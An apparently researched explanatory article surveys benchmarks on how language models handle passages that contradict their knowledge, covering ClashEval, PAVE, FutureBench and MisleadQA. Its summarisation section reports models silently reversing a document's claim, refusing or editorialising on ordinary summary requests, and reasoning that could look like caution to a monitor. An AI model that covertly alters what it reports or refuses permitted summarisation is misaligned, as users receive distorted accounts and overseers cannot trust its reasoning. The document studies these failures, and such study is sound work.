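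A language model can grade answers wrongly even when the request is clear and the answer key is right. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The expected answer was "yes". The model's response repeated the passage, including its statement that most tooth pain needs no dentist, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The sample is small, but the error matters here because it penalises false answers that are faithful to the passage.

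### Accepting disagreement if the model discloses it

A test could also require the model to say when its answer departs from the evidence. If a passage says wood floats because it is magnetic, a good answer would report that explanation and add that wood actually floats because it is buoyant. A model that answered "buoyant" without mentioning the passage would lose marks, because the reader might assume the answer came from the source.

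Scoring works best when a model gets one score for reporting the passage accurately and another for its own answer. On the 100 invented claims, a model that reported every passage accurately and then sided with whichever source was right would score 100% on its reports and 98% on its own answers. A model that gave only one answer per claim could not achieve both scores, because the passage is wrong on 10 of the claims, and on those the faithful answer differs from the correct one.

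In a free-text version of their test, Sun and colleagues gave full marks for reporting both sides of a conflict but only partial marks if the response then preferred one. In one of their grading examples, sources disagree on whether the United Nations has 193 or 194 members. A response that reported both figures and then chose 193, the correct number, would get only partial marks. This rule is reasonable for a test of neutral reporting, but it would discourage a model from correcting its sources.

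Disclosure is also easy to fake, because a model could attach a warning to every answer. On the 100 invented claims, it would flag all 26 conflicts but also raise 74 false alarms. A fair test therefore has to include passages that agree with the model.

Asking models to disclose conflicts can also lower their accuracy when there are none. In another FaithEval task, Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the passages disagreed. When they gave the same instruction with ordinary, consistent passages, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

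### Abstentions and half-true claims

A model that can't tell which source is right may decline to answer. Suppose it abstains on all 26 conflicts among the invented claims, and gets 72 claims right and 2 wrong. Counting abstentions as errors gives it a score of 72%, the lowest of any model so far, while leaving them out gives it 97%, almost as high as the model that always follows the right source.

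A better method is to set a price for mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points, then:

- always following the evidence earns 90 − 10k
- abstaining on every conflict earns 72 − 2k

Abstaining is better when k is greater than 2.25. Someone checking a pub quiz answer would probably do better to follow the evidence, while someone checking a drug dose would want the model to abstain.

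Abstention can also be the faithful answer. In Hagström and colleagues' DRUID dataset, every claim has a verdict, but about half of the claim-passage pairs have a passage that is insufficient to judge the claim. A model that read every passage perfectly would have to answer "none" for those pairs. If it were scored against the verdicts, those answers would count as errors, and it could be right on at most 49% of the pairs, even if every other passage pointed to the correct verdict.

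Studies also differ in what they accept as an abstention. FaithEval counts "unknown" as right only in its task with unanswerable questions. On that task, Phi-3-medium scored 7.4% when the response had to contain that exact word and 25.3% when other phrases counted too. But those phrases included "not", which can easily appear in a response that answers the question. Response format also matters. Without evidence, the models Mo and colleagues tested expressed uncertainty less often in free text than when "uncertain" was one of the options.

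Half-true claims need different treatment, because "half true" is a judgement about the claim, whereas an abstention withholds judgement. Suppose someone claims that a city cut its budget and raised taxes, when it only cut its budget. Under DRUID's labelling rules, a passage showing that taxes stayed the same refutes the claim, because one part is wrong. A model that answers "false" is then faithful to an accurate passage and makes no factual mistake, but it disagrees with a verdict of "half true".

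Giving half marks for near misses doesn't solve this, because if "half true" earns half a mark whenever the verdict is "true" or "false", a model that always answers "half true" will score at least 50%. Splitting the claim works better here, since the budget and the taxes can each have their own stance and verdict. Splitting doesn't help when a claim is literally true but leaves out something important, so a grader would have to check whether the response supplies the missing fact.

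## Whether models keep right answers and give up wrong ones

Researchers measure the rates of persistence and correction separately by recording the model's answer before it sees any evidence, then supplying wrong evidence where that answer was right and correct evidence where it was wrong. The names for the two rates vary. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), which tests models in several languages, uses "stubborn rate" and "persuasion rate".

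### ClashEval and the size of the error

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had GPT-4o write about 1,300 questions from web pages on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. The researchers then made altered copies of the passage, with errors ranging from slight to absurd. They multiplied most numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10. A name like Bob Green became Rob Greene in a slight change and Blob Lawnface in an absurd one.

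They tested six models that were current in mid-2024:

| | Persistence: kept a right answer against a wrong passage | Adopted the wrong passage's answer | Correction: dropped a wrong answer for a right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 53% | 79% |

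The models had fairly similar correction rates but very different persistence rates. According to the paper's abstract, models override their own correct answers over 60% of the time, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so that often. The paper's overall accuracy score is the average of the persistence and correction rates. Llama 3 8B scored 50%, the same as a model that copied every passage would.

Wrong passages became less persuasive as the errors grew. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source page gave as 30 mg. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20. It changed its answer to 30 when the passage said 30 and to 45 when the passage said 45, but stayed at 20 when the passage said 3, 12 or 300. It therefore resisted the least plausible doses but accepted one that was 50% too high, an error a reader might also miss. The persistence rates therefore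 depend on the mix of errors, since a test with more absurd passages would produce higher rates.

An absurd passage can even help a model correct a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrongly answered Kharkiv when asked for a man's birthplace without a passage, but correctly answered Simferopol when given a passage that said "Simpsonsopolis". It may have inferred the real name from the made-up one or from the rest of the page.

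Models were also less likely to follow the passage when they were more confident in their prior answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words in that answer. For every 10 points more confidence, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and the model. This is sensible if confident answers are more often right, but the effect is modest.

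This pattern can also disappear under a different prompt. Jeripity Venkata compared well-known facts with obscure ones. When a contradictory sentence came with no competing answer, most of the newer models followed it at least 95% of the time for both kinds of fact. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which followed it only 72% of the time for the best-known facts.

Wu and colleagues also added four related documents to the original one. This made GPT-4o harder to mislead, raising its persistence from 36% to 54% while lowering its correction only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus became harder to correct, as its correction fell from 90% to 78% and its persistence hardly changed.

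### PAVE, a test with fact-checked claims

ClashEval uses questions written for the test. In June 2026, Sun, Shang and colleagues published PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), which applies the same idea to real claims. PAVE contains 10,866 claims labeled true or false, although the figure in the paper's introduction is "over 7,000". The claims come from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and from QuanTemp, a dataset of claims about numbers.

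Each claim has a passage of correct evidence, and the researchers used GPT-4o to make false versions in two ways. In the first, it replaced names, dates and other key details in the correct passage. In the second, it wrote convincing but invented evidence for the wrong verdict.

Before showing any evidence, the researchers asked each model about each claim ten times and counted its answer as steady only if all ten runs agreed. They then sorted the answers into four states by whether they were steady and whether they were right. Separating steady answers from unsteady ones is useful because a model that confidently rejects good evidence has a different problem from one that was guessing.

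There are three main scores:

- The persistence rate (PR) is the share of right prior answers that are still right after the model reads false evidence.
- The correction rate (CR) is the share of wrong prior answers that become right after it reads correct evidence.
- The margin is CR − (1 − PR), or CR + PR − 1. It compares how often correct evidence fixes an answer with how often false evidence spoils one.

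A model that follows all the evidence it is given has a correction rate of 1 and a persistence rate of 0, so its margin is 0. A model that ignores all the evidence also has a margin of 0. To get a positive margin, a model has to treat true and false evidence differently.

The margins in the paper's main table each add a margin for steady answers to one for unsteady answers, so they can range from −2 to 2. DeepSeek-V3's steady answers have a margin of 0.7170 + 0.4075 − 1 = 0.1245, and its unsteady answers have a margin of 0.4405 + 0.6699 − 1 = 0.1104, for a total of 0.2349, which rounds to 0.235. The sum gives both groups equal weight, even though only 7% of DeepSeek's answers were unsteady. The last column below gives an ordinary margin over all claims, from −1 to 1, calculated from the paper's before-and-after rates.

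| | Right before evidence | Persistence | Correction | Published margin (−2 to 2) | Margin over all claims (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 70% | 43% | +0.235 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 55% | 52% | +0.085 | +0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 49% | 53% | −0.004 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 51% | 32% | −0.115 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 62% | 27% | −0.190 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 40% | 27% | −0.521 | −0.33 |
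| Llama3-8B | 61% | 31% | 34% | −0.661 | −0.36 |

DeepSeek-V3 ranks first and Llama3-8B last on either calculation, but Qwen3-32B and Mistral-7B swap places. Mistral's results deserve little weight because it got 15% of the answers right on a two-way test, where random guessing would get about half.

A model's accuracy without evidence is a poor guide to its persistence. Qwen3-32B had by far the best accuracy before seeing evidence, at 87.72%, but got only 44.70% of all the claims right after reading false evidence. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 64.17% to 45.06%. The final scores are practically tied, though the researchers describe the result as a reversal of the ranking. Qwen lost about half of its right answers, while DeepSeek lost 30%. Qwen's rates also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for persistence on steady answers, against 0.02 for DeepSeek.

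All seven models corrected a smaller share of their steady wrong answers than of their unsteady ones. GPT-4o-mini, for example, corrected 25% of its steady wrong answers and 58% of its unsteady ones. For right answers, the pattern varied by model. DeepSeek kept 72% of its steady right answers and 44% of its unsteady ones, but Qwen and Llama kept a slightly larger share of their unsteady ones.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 models of four sizes, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The margin rose with size, reaching 0.50 for the largest. Persistence fell between the 3-billion and 8-billion models, then recovered at 70 billion, where correction also rose sharply. The two smallest models had negative margins, which the researchers attribute to the models holding on to wrong answers. This is good evidence that the margin rises with size within one family, but larger models didn't always do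 better across families, since Qwen3-32B did worse than the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

### Why false evidence worked better than true evidence

Sun, Shang and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B as "stubborn" because they often kept wrong answers. That description doesn't fit Llama3-8B, which also gave up 69% of its right answers. It changed its answer twice as often when given false evidence as when given true evidence. Neither stubbornness nor gullibility can explain this difference, since either would affect how it responds to both kinds of evidence.

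A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of evidence weren't equally clear. GPT-4o wrote many of the false passages to argue for a verdict, whereas the correct evidence consists of excerpts from real pages. For the false claim that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts, the "correct" evidence says that he signed the law nearly five years earlier and that many people saw it as a blueprint for federal legislation. It doesn't mention the state's finances, so a model that believed the claim would have no reason to change its answer.

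ClashEval avoids most of this problem because its true and false passages are nearly the same text. Its correction rates are 79% to 90%, far above PAVE's 27% to 53%. The tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of PAVE's correct evidence isn't enough to show whether the claim is true.

PAVE's results also varied greatly with the dataset. The researchers ran Llama3-8B and Phi-4 on 3,000 claims from PUBHEALTH, a set of health claims with more than two possible verdicts. Llama corrected 74% of its steady wrong answers, compared with 31% in the main test, and its published margin rose from −0.661 to −0.007. The paper presents these results as consistent with the main ones, and in one place describes Llama's slightly negative margin as positive. However, the results seem to suggest that the −0.661 margin depends as much on the evidence as on the model.

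Some of the false passages are also weak. One of the paper's examples concerns a claim about American airstrikes in Yemen in the spring of 2025. After the replacements, the passage describes strikes in Oman in March 2026, during "President Joe Biden's second term". This doesn't contradict the claim, so a model that keeps its answer hasn't resisted contradictory evidence. Three people checked a sample of 100 false passages, and a majority judged that 88 gave the intended misleading signal. Passages with replaced details passed slightly more often than newly written ones (90% against 86%), but the newly written passages misled every model except Llama3-8B more often. Sun, Shang and colleagues note that Xie and colleagues had found a similar result earlier.

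The PAVE prompt allows only "support" or "refute", and the researchers removed cases in which a model declined to answer. When Hagström and colleagues gave a similar Llama model a third option, many of the prior answers it dropped became "none". Some of the changes in PAVE may therefore come from a model that would have abstained if the prompt had allowed it.

The prompt calls for a verdict based on "the provided information and your internal knowledge", which makes the test fairer because a model that rejects a false passage is following its instructions. The persistence rates aren't comparable with those from prompts that restrict the model to the passage.

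### New facts and old mistakes

PAVE also includes 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, collected from Wikipedia's current events pages. The researchers tested each model only on claims that it had wrongly refuted and that concerned events after its training data ended, and they supplied correct evidence. This part of the test doesn't measure persistence, because the model's training data doesn't cover these events.

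| Wrong answers that correct evidence fixed | New events | Older fact-checked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 25% | 53% |

Sun, Shang and colleagues conclude that models generally adopt new information more readily than they correct existing errors. Five of the seven models fit this pattern. Gemini and Phi-4 do the opposite, perhaps because they respond cautiously to unfamiliar events.

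But every claim about new events is true, so the right answer is always "support". A model that says "support" whenever a passage is on the same subject as the claim would score close to 100%. Llama3-8B's 97% could reflect this habit as easily as learning from the passages. The older claims are a harder test because some are true and some are false.

The researchers left out new claims that a model got right without evidence, because they couldn't tell sound prediction from luck. One was that Everton played its last match at its Goodison Park stadium on 18 May 2025. GPT-4o-mini accepted this claim even though it stated that its knowledge ended in October 2023.

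### FutureBench and the power of the prompt

The more recent *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, November 2026) contains 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from before the models' training data ended, and 1,802 concern later events. Lai and Huang plan to add newer events over time and to reuse the old ones as later models' training data comes to include them.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length for each question. One supports the right answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one contains no answer. The researchers first asked each question without a passage (the no-context probe) to find out which answers each model already knew. They asked each question only once, so FutureBench, unlike PAVE, can't separate answers a model gives consistently from lucky guesses.

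They then compared two main prompts. "Baseline" tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if the two conflict, to give the answer it believes. "Verify" tells it to check that the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, to base its answer mainly on the passage, and to abstain if the passage is unreliable.

| Baseline → Verify | Adopted the false answer to a question it had answered correctly | Answered correctly from a true passage about a later event |
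|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% → 82.3% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% → 70.4% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% → 79.6% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% → 82.3% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% → 89.0% | 86.6% → 82.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% → 56.0% |

The second column is close to a correction rate, because the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about later events without a passage. However, when asked without a passage, they were told to abstain if they didn't know, so many of their "wrong" prior answers were probably abstentions. Accepting the passage's answer is easier for a model that had no answer than for one that had a wrong answer.

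The first column measures persistence only approximately, since a model that rejects the false answer might abstain or make a different mistake. But it shows how much persistence depends on the prompt. o4-mini was the hardest of the five models to mislead with the Baseline prompt, but with Verify it adopted four in five of the false answers, about as many as Llama 4 Maverick.

To separate the two parts of the Verify prompt, Lai and Huang tested a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 questions about later events, this prompt raised o4-mini's share of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%, and Verify lowered it only slightly, to 95.6%. The share also rose and then fell in the other four models tested this way. The instruction to prioritize the passage seems to cause the increase, and the check seems to reverse some of it. For Llama 4 Maverick, the check more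 than offset the increase. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the two instructions.

With Verify, a model that notices a false passage is also supposed to abstain rather than give the right answer from memory. Models using it often rejected true passages and accepted false ones. One question asked which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in April 2021. Using Verify, o4-mini abstained when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but answered "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage gave that false name. GPT-5.1 made this pair of errors on 186 questions that it had answered correctly from both passages with Baseline.

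A third kind of prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted. On questions the models had answered correctly without a passage, this cut the rate of false answers to 12.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.8% for DeepSeek-V3. With true passages about the earlier events, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for all five models. Changing the instruction restored most of the right answers, so the models evidently still had them available when they adopted false ones.

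FutureBench shares one of PAVE's weaknesses, which is that its false passages probably state their answers more plainly than its true ones do. With Baseline, DeepSeek-V3 gave the planted answer for 93.4% of the false passages about later events, but the right answer for only 82.7% of the true ones. It could give only 1.3% of the right answers before seeing the passages, so it had almost no basis for favoring the false ones. Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1 show smaller gaps in the same direction. This difference in clarity would make models look somewhat easier to mislead and harder to correct than they would with equally clear passages.

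People didn't check the grading either. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the passages, also graded the answers. GPT-5.1's labels matched Gemini's on 92% of a sample of 200, and most of the mismatches were on answers that Gemini had labeled as wrong for some other reason.

### True passages about the wrong thing

Accurate evidence can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested passages that are accurate but concern a different person, place or date from the question. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, such a passage might correctly give the figure for 2016. A matching false passage would present the 2016 figure as the one for 2015.

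The researchers tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to abstain. On questions the models had answered correctly without a passage, the false passage led them to the planted answer 75.4% of the time, and the accurate but inapplicable passage did so 29.3% of the time. Some of the original answers must have been lucky guesses, so not every change was a loss of knowledge.

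Adding a correct passage reduced the rate at which inapplicable evidence misled the models to 0.9%, but false evidence still misled them 21.0% of the time. That rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. A search engine's ranking could therefore determine whether a model keeps a right answer, even if the correct page is among the results.

### The newest models

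The newest model in FutureBench, GPT-5.1, was already a year old when the results appeared. Luo and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, but only on questions that all of them had answered correctly, so the results can show whether models keep right answers but not whether they give up wrong ones. Their own questions, on psychology, economics and health, come from a set of advanced exam questions, and every model had to answer each one correctly at least 80% of the time. Even so, the models adopted false answers more often on these questions than on the older datasets, especially in psychology. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models than like GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 5.

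A new model that reliably keeps its right answers doesn't necessarily give up its wrong ones. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models with a user's assertions about an image, not with retrieved text. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions least often but also accepted the fewest corrections, while Grok 4.6 gave in almost as rarely and accepted considerably more corrections.

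## Reporting a source the model disbelieves

When a user asks only for a summary, the summary should report the document's claims as written, even if they are false. Summaries are therefore a cleaner test of faithfulness than questions about whether a claim is true, because a model answering those questions may have good reason to reject its evidence.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models summarize claims they reject as accurately as claims they accept. Its dataset, FaithConflict, has 940 pairs of documents that differ only in the claim.

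### One template, two claims

The researchers wrote templates in the style of an institution's announcement, averaging 264 words, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. They filled each template twice. The "confirming" version has a claim the model should accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the "opposing" version has one it should reject, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Because the rest of the text stays the same, any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the claim. The main score is:

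Faithfulness gap = % of confirming documents reported faithfully − % of opposing documents reported faithfully

A model that reports every claim as written has a gap of 0, but so does a model that distorts both kinds of claim equally often. The gap therefore means little without the two rates used to calculate it.

The pairs fall into three groups:

- 386 "safety" pairs, of which 282 concern stereotypes about social groups and 104 concern health or scientific misinformation
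- 248 "capability" pairs about plain facts and mathematics
- 306 "subjective" pairs about contested questions in history, politics and science

The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, from eight model families. Nineteen were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The other three were larger systems, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they queried in May 2026. Sonnet 4.6 is the newest of these, released in February 2026. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in one part of the study, but got empty or unusable output. The basic prompt asked for a one-sentence summary.

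### Eight kinds of summary

A language model, Qwen2.5 32B, sorted the summaries into eight kinds and counted two of them as faithful. These examples come from runs in which the models reasoned before answering:

| Kind of summary | Claim in the document | What the model did | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | Universal basic income reduces poverty | Reported this as the study's conclusion | Yes |
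| Separate disclaimer | The MMR vaccine causes autism | Reported the claim, then added a bracketed note that it contradicts established evidence | Yes |
| Hedging | Nuclear energy is essential for addressing climate change | Wrote that a "purportedly" large collaboration "claims" to have confirmed this | No |
| Editorial label | The Rwandan genocide was an inevitable product of tribal hatred | Wrote that the document tries to "falsely legitimize" the claim | No |
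| Correction | Genetics is the main determinant of intelligence | Reported the claim, then called it an oversimplification | No |
| Recasting as fiction or fabrication | A stereotype about Muslims | Called the document "fabricated and misleading" | No |
| Refusal | Black people are less intelligent | Declined to summarise the document | No |
| Silent reversal | Same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children | Wrote that the study found no evidence of harm | No |

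Silent reversal is the most harmful because readers come away believing the opposite of what the document claimed. They would notice a refusal, but they have no sign that the claim was changed.

The hedging rule is strict enough to cover phrases such as "according to the document", which many careful writers would use for a surprising finding. The one-sentence limit also leaves little room for a separate disclaimer, so a model that expresses doubt will often do so inside the sentence, where it counts as a failure.

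### Which claims the models changed

Every checkpoint was less faithful to the opposing documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some of the results were:

| | Confirming | Opposing | Gap | Gap, safety | Gap, capability | Gap, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5% | 85.0% | 13.5 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 2.6 |
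| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 |

The models summarised nearly all of the confirming documents faithfully, so the gap doesn't come from an inability to summarise.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful. The evidence for this is good within model families, but the pattern doesn't hold across them. The gap more than tripled between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and in all five open families the final version of the larger model had the larger gap. But the open model Tulu 3 8B had a gap of 23.2 points, larger than GPT-4o's or DeepSeek-V3's.

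Claude Sonnet was faithful to 66.7% of the opposing documents overall, but the rate varied widely by subject. It was faithful to 87.5% of those containing health or scientific misinformation, compared with 76.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 64.4% for GPT-4o, but to only 64.3% of those with false mathematics and 25.2% of those that stereotyped a social group. Of its roughly 313 failures, about 211 involved stereotypes and only 13 involved health or science. A dataset with fewer stereotypes would have given a much smaller gap.

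Most of Claude's failures were also visible. Nearly 60% were refusals, and many of the rest were corrections to false facts or mathematics. Claude silently reversed 1.3% of the opposing safety documents, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o and 27.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's subtitle describes models that "silently override" their task, which fits Llama considerably better than Claude.

On the subjective documents, the gap was close to zero for every model. Zahraei and colleagues explain that a model has to hold a firm belief before it will change a claim. That is plausible, but they inferred the models' beliefs from the topic of each claim. The subjective group includes the claim that the Armenian genocide is disputed and exaggerated for political purposes, which most of these models would probably reject with some confidence. The gap can also be small when a model makes errors on both sides,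 as when one version of Tulu 3 8B silently reversed 6.2% of the confirming subjective documents and 5.2% of the opposing ones.

The researchers repeated the test with three other tasks. One asked whether the document supported or contradicted the claim, the stance question used in fact-checking datasets such as DRUID. The claim was the document's own conclusion, so the correct answer was always "support". The gap was 36.8 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 37.2 for Claude and 6.6 for DeepSeek-V3. Some models got the stance wrong even though the document stated its conclusion plainly and they had been told not to use their own knowledge. A low score on stance labels can therefore reflect disagreement with the text as well as poor reading.

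In another task, the models had to extract the conclusion in the document's own words. The gap fell to 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but rose to 45.4 points for Claude.

### Reasoning before the summary

Asking a model to think step by step about the document's claims increased the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. The gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 20.5 to 21.1 for GPT-4o. The exceptions included the final versions of Tulu 3 at both sizes, so the effect doesn't occur in all large or heavily trained models.

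Silent reversals became rarer with reasoning, an improvement the total doesn't show. Llama 3.1 70B reversed 27.5% of the opposing safety documents without reasoning and 14.0% with it, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 14.5% to 6.2%. With reasoning, Llama hedged on 30.3% of these documents and added a correction to 16.8%. Its summaries were less faithful overall but less likely to leave readers believing the opposite of the source.

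Claude's results changed the most. With reasoning, it reported only 10.3% of the opposing documents faithfully, and its rate for confirming documents fell from 99.0% to 42.4%. It often decided that the document was a fabrication, a parody or a test. Claude was right to be suspicious, because the researchers had invented the studies, but it had still broken the instruction to summarise. The drop for confirming documents suggests that Claude was reacting partly to the template's grand claims and lack of data, as well as to the specific claim inserted into it.

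Zahraei and colleagues also classified the reasoning of the three larger systems. In 65.1% of the opposing cases they could classify, Claude argued that the document was untrustworthy and used this to justify not reporting its claim. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure or style and then change the claim without saying so. The researchers warn that a monitor reading Claude's reasoning would see what looks like responsible caution. This would mainly mislead a monitor that can't see the user's request, because the request shows that the user didn't ask for a credibility check. GPT-4o's reasoning gives a monitor much less evidence of the failure.

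### Telling the model to be faithful

A simple remedy is to ask for faithfulness outright. The researchers tested 15 of the checkpoints with a prompt that told them to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. These are the rates for opposing documents:

| | Basic prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
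| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% |

Ten checkpoints improved, four got worse and one stayed the same, although the paper's text counts five as worse. The strict prompt almost closed the gap for GPT-4o, whose rate for confirming documents was 99.7%. For this model at least, that is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that no wording can switch the behaviour off. GPT-4o still occasionally reversed a document's claim without saying so. When a document claimed that any dose of nuclear radiation causes immediate death, the model wrote that the study had found evidence refuting this.

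Claude's improvement came mostly from mathematics, where its rate rose from 64.3% to 91.3%. On stereotypes, the rate rose only from 25.2% to 39.7%. The instruction to add nothing evidently stopped many of Claude's corrections but did less to reduce its refusals.

Gemma 3 12B got worse because the strict prompt banned disclaimers along with other comments. With the basic prompt, it often reported a stereotype and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. With the strict prompt, its faithfulness rate on these documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A prompt that asked for an accurate summary and allowed a separate note might have avoided this drop, but the researchers didn't test one.

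### Where in training the gap appears

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages after it has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. A last stage of reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have public checkpoints from each stage, which allowed Zahraei and colleagues to measure the gap after each one:

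| Faithfulness gap, in points | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO made the gap at least about twice as large in every case, while reinforcement learning changed it by less than 4 points. After SFT, the larger Tulu model had the smaller gap, so size alone doesn't explain why large models do badly.

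DPO also changed how the models failed. Tulu 3 70B was faithful to 90.9% of the opposing safety documents after SFT but to only 36.3% after DPO, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging was rare after SFT and rose slightly after DPO, from 2.3% to 4.9%, so these figures don't support the researchers' claim that DPO trained away the hedges that would have made the changes visible. DPO seems to have turned faithful summaries directly into reversals.

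To test whether safety training was responsible, the researchers trained models from Llama 3.1 8B on the Tulu 3 data, with and without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related. After DPO, leaving out those examples reduced the gap on safety documents from 40.4 to 32.9 points, while the gap on facts and mathematics grew from 20.8 to 25.0. About four-fifths of the safety gap therefore remained, although Zahraei and colleagues call safety data a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics. The classifier may have missed some examples, but the model's average on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4, so the filter clearly removed much of the safety training.

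A broader preference for true statements could explain more of the gap. The researchers suspect that preference data often mark a faithful summary of a false document as the worse answer. They examined this with Tulu 3's reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people would prefer an answer. It favoured the faithful answer in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics, 50.0% on health misinformation and 23.1% on false statements of plain fact. The researchers acknowledge that these scores don't show what DPO itself learned. A second test with real model outputs gave less clear results. But rerunning DPO on 1,119 pairs that favoured faithful summaries cut one Tulu model's gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which is fairly direct evidence that the preference data matter. The researchers didn't measure whether this retraining made the model less safe or less capable.

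### What happens during supervised fine-tuning

The small gaps after SFT were measured only at the end of that stage. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested three older models, Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B, throughout SFT. They used passages that contradicted well-known facts and instructions such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". During training on one dataset, Llama 2 went from following the supplied text 30% of the time to 60%, then fell back to about 35%. Its scores on standard tests kept rising after this decline began. Telling the models to prioritize the passage didn't prevent the drop.

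The researchers' explanation starts from two kinds of training example. Some questions, such as which instrument Emmy played, require the passage because the model has never heard of Emmy. Others, such as which instrument Einstein played, also come with a passage, but the model can answer them from memory. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on the first kind, and correcting them teaches it to use the passage. After that, most of the remaining improvement comes from the second kind, where relying on memory reduces errors further.

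Their experiments support this account. Removing examples about countries and capitals didn't stop the drop on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't just memorising the facts in the test. Keeping only the examples that came with a passage didn't stop it either. But when the researchers removed the quarter of examples that the model could answer most easily without the passage, reliance on the passage barely fell. They also proved that a simplified one-layer model behaves this way, under assumptions that real models don't fully meet.

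*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) gives a related explanation. In the three training sets it examined, few examples depended on text the user supplied, which may teach a model to give such text less weight.

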